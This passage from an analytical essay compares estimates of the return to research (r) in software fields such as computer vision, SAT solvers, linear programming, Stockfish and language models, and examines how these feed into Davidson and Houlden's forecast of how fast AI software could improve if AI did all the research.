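A is software efficiency, I is research input and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work, and β is positive if improvements get harder to find. Here r no longer means the exchange rate between training and runtime compute, but the return to research, λ/β. Doubling all the research ever done in a field multiplies efficiency by about 2^r.

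Whether r is above or below 1 matters for forecasts of AI progress. If AI systems do all the research, and doubling the efficiency of their software also doubles the research input, then I is proportional to A and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). This growth rate rises over time if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1.

As their measure of research input, Erdil and colleagues counted the authors of papers on each subject in OpenAlex, a database of publications. In steady growth, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. They also made a second estimate by combining the data with broad prior assumptions. In the table, the growth in authors comes from working backward from their results:

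| Field | Growth in authors per year | r from dividing growth rates | Median r, second estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 89% | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 58% | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 9% | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 8% | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

Computer vision has the shortest doubling time, but SAT has the highest return because its number of authors grew slowly. The intervals are wide because there is only one figure for total gain in each field. They are still much narrower than the range that the prior assumptions alone allowed, about 0.03 to 37.5.

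The high return for SAT depends on a doubling time of two years, which nobody measured. If the doubling time were 3.0 to 3.7 years, dividing the growth rates would give an r of 2.3 to 2.8. Grace's summary range for SAT competitions, 5–15% a year, corresponds to a doubling every 5 to 14 years and an r between 0.6 and 1.7.

The choice of research input matters just as much. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues counted only researchers whose papers also had a deep learning label. They warn that such narrow counts can grow very fast in a young field because they start from a low base. If a broader count had grown half as fast, r would be 2.9.

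They also call the doubling times "necessarily coarse approximations" because software efficiency has many dimensions. For example, a narrow benchmark may become much easier while a broader one barely changes.

### The estimate for Stockfish

The data for Stockfish are much better, with 255 measurements of efficiency and daily counts of the tests its developers ran. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the full equation, they got an r of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

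Dividing growth rates is valid only if efficiency has settled into steady growth. With an r of 0.83 and testing growing by 23% a year, efficiency would settle at a growth rate of about 19% a year. At the fitted values of λ and β, a growth rate of 55% would shrink by about a sixth each year. By this estimate, Stockfish's efficiency was still growing faster than the growth in testing could sustain.

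The link between testing and progress is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but it may not be entirely causal, because developers might run more tests when a line of work already looks promising.

The Stockfish case also shows that r depends on how A is measured. Multiplying A by a constant leaves r unchanged, but raising A to a power c multiplies r by c. Converting Elo into compute with the constant 210 instead of 143 raises A to the power 0.68, which lowers r from 0.83 to 0.56. Switching between training and runtime compute also changes r. In Hex, ten times the training replaces 15 times the search, so r would be 1.18 times as high measured in runtime compute as in training compute.

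### From image recognition to forecasts of AI progress

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, forecast how fast AI software would improve if AI did all the research and the amount of computing hardware stayed fixed. They started with the return for computer vision, which they considered the best-quality data, and left out the estimates for SAT, linear programming and chess. They then adjusted it in five steps:

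| Step | r |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Convert training savings into an equivalent number of AI copies | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after initial training | 4 |
| Allow for no growth in compute for experiments | 3 |
| Replace the 9-month doubling time with 16 months | 1.7 |
| Allow for worsening returns as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

Their range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, and they estimate about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

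Davidson and Houlden address the mismatch between training and runtime gains by converting gains into AI copies. They measure software by how many copies of an AI could run on the same hardware, and count a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of copies. They assume that doubling training efficiency is worth two doublings in copies. Half a doubling comes from smaller models needing less compute to run. The rest comes from greater capability, which they estimate from small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity.

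If doubling training efficiency were worth only 1.18 doublings, as in Hex, the same steps would give an r of about 0.7, and progress would slow down. Hex is a poor model of AI research, but the result shows how much the forecast depends on this conversion rate, which nobody has measured for this kind of work.

The change from 9 to 16 months comes from choosing a different reference scale. Davidson and Houlden reason that researchers found some improvements easily because growing hardware kept making new methods worthwhile, and that this would stop if hardware stayed fixed. They therefore switched to Hernandez and Brown's measurement at AlexNet's fixed accuracy, which alone reduces r by 44%.

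Anson Ho of Epoch AI sees two errors in forecasts of this kind. Some assume that the training compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, but his best guess is tenfold. Using his figure would roughly double r in the simple calculation that divides growth rates, because ln 10 / ln 3 is 2.1. He also thinks the forecasts credit research with gains that came from larger training budgets, which would make r too high.

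Gundlach and colleagues' estimates show roughly how large that second error could be. With the same growth in researchers, a 20-fold gain for small models would imply a return only 37% as high as the return implied by a 3,360-fold gain at the largest budgets. Davidson and Houlden's change to 16 months already corrects for part of this. Ho considers the net effect unclear but suspects that limited compute would be a strong bottleneck.

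### Algorithms as a share of hardware progress

One can also compare the contributions of algorithms and hardware within each field, instead of comparing speeds. Grace concluded in 2013 that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats this range "with low confidence" and adds no data from after 2013.

The range fits chess, Go and physics simulations, where Grace attributed about half of the progress to hardware, but it fits solvers less well. If hardware speed doubled every two years, the 5–15% annual improvement in SAT competitions was 14–40% of hardware progress, measured in doublings. Mixed-integer programming solvers roughly doubled in speed each year in her data, which would be 200% of hardware progress.

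Later measurements also give a wide range:

| Case | Gain from algorithms | Gain from hardware | Algorithms relative to hardware, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, 20 years | 9 | 20 | 73% |
| Mixed-integer programming, 20 years | 50 | 20 | 131% |
| Stockfish, 2013–2021 | 32 | 8 | 167% |
| Language models, small budgets, 11 years | 20 | 45 | 79% |
| Language models, largest budgets, 11 years | 3,360 | 45 | 213% |

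The hardware figure for language models extends the 32-fold gain over ten years that Gundlach and colleagues give by one more year.

Shares are easier to compare across fields than doubling times because researchers can use the same measure for both parts of a share. In linear programming, for example, both parts are reductions in running time. A share of 73% therefore means much the same thing in any field that measures it this way, even if one field counts seconds and another counts operations.

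The share has to be calculated in doublings, though, because a share of Elo points can greatly exaggerate software's contribution, as it did in the Rebel match.

Shares also depend on the scale of the test and on what counts as hardware progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent AI progress came from more compute and half from software, which puts software's contribution at 100% of compute's. This figure isn't comparable with the 213% in the table because developers got more compute by spending more as well as by buying faster chips.

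Some people who forecast AI progress see the similar contributions of algorithms and hardware as a coincidence that needs explaining. One possible explanation is that faster computers cause algorithmic progress by letting researchers run more experiments and use methods that work well only at large scale, such as gradient methods for linear programming on GPUs. Another is that a third factor, such as a growing number of researchers, drives both.

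There may be less to explain than Grace's summary suggests. The shares in the table differ by a factor of about three, and neither explanation predicts shares near 100%. People also tend to study fields where algorithms have visibly improved, whereas in Sherry and Thompson's broader survey, just under half of the algorithm families had hardly improved.

### Whether chess and solvers are evidence about AI

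In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano wanted to learn from chess how easy it is to improve software in general. In the discussion that followed, he accepted that improving tree search differs from improving neural networks. But if doubling research effort doubled performance in several unrelated fields, he would take that as evidence that neural networks behave similarly. If such returns proved rare, he would be less willing to expect them from AI research.

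A commenter objected that chess is far from typical, arguing that a field with such a long record must have progressed unusually slowly and that people study chess partly because its progress was so smooth. Other problems became easy after a single paper, or improved almost entirely because of hardware. The ease of measuring progress in chess is therefore no reason to expect AI to progress in the same way.

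Christiano replied that he knew of very few sudden breakthroughs on problems people already cared about, and that he would gladly study those too. He thought chess had cleaner data mainly because its measure of performance had stayed the same, while image recognition had moved on to harder tasks. SAT has some of the same problem, since results depend heavily on which formulas are used.

Sherry and Thompson's survey partly supports the commenter, since some algorithm families improved enormously through a single new algorithm. Chess and linear programming since 2000 lie between these and the many that hardly improved. A forecaster who looks only at fields with smooth records will therefore underestimate how much fields can differ. But the survey covers textbook problems and worst-case running times, so it can't show how often sudden breakthroughs occur in commercially important software.

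Grace recommends giving more weight to competitions and to problems that were chosen before anyone saw how much they would improve. By that standard, her SAT data are better evidence than her figures for mixed-integer programming, which attracted attention because of its rapid progress. She also expects qualities that are easy to measure to improve faster than others, partly because developers use the measurements to guide their work. If she is right, progress on benchmarks is faster than general progress in both solvers and AI.

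Another objection is that solver developers have spent decades refining programs for precisely defined problems, whereas AI may advance more through new ideas about how to frame a problem. Christiano answered that machine learning is also "a slow accumulation of little tricks".

Gundlach and colleagues' results count against that answer. Of their 3,360-fold gain, a factor of about 1,300 comes from two changes, the Transformer and a better balance of model size and data. In chess, the switch to a neural network probably accounts for a factor of only about 2 in Stockfish's 32-fold gain. But the language-model figures rely on a long extrapolation and leave out gains from better training data, which could have come in many small steps.

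Chess and Go programs now use neural networks themselves, which further complicates the comparison. One participant in the discussion pointed out that the Go program KataGo reaches a strong amateur level on a single processor core while considering only one continuation per move. Older programs could not reach that level even on large clusters. In this participant's view, most of that improvement came from hardware that made it practical to train large networks, so it is weak evidence about the return to inventing algorithms. hippke replied that the strength of Leela, which also uses a neural network, rises with runtime compute in much the same way as that of older engines. This reply concerns search during a game and does not address the objection about training.

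Christiano's argument is sound if the returns to research really are similar across fields, but the existing estimates are too imprecise to show whether they are. The 90% intervals for computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT and linear programming all include every value of r from 1.28 to 2.42. The estimate for Stockfish, 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, is below all of these values. Davidson and Houlden's range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software is almost the same as the interval for reinforcement learning alone. To narrow their range with evidence from other fields, researchers would need yearly measurements of efficiency at a fixed scale, along with data on research effort. Of the software fields that Erdil and colleagues examined, only chess had such a detailed record.
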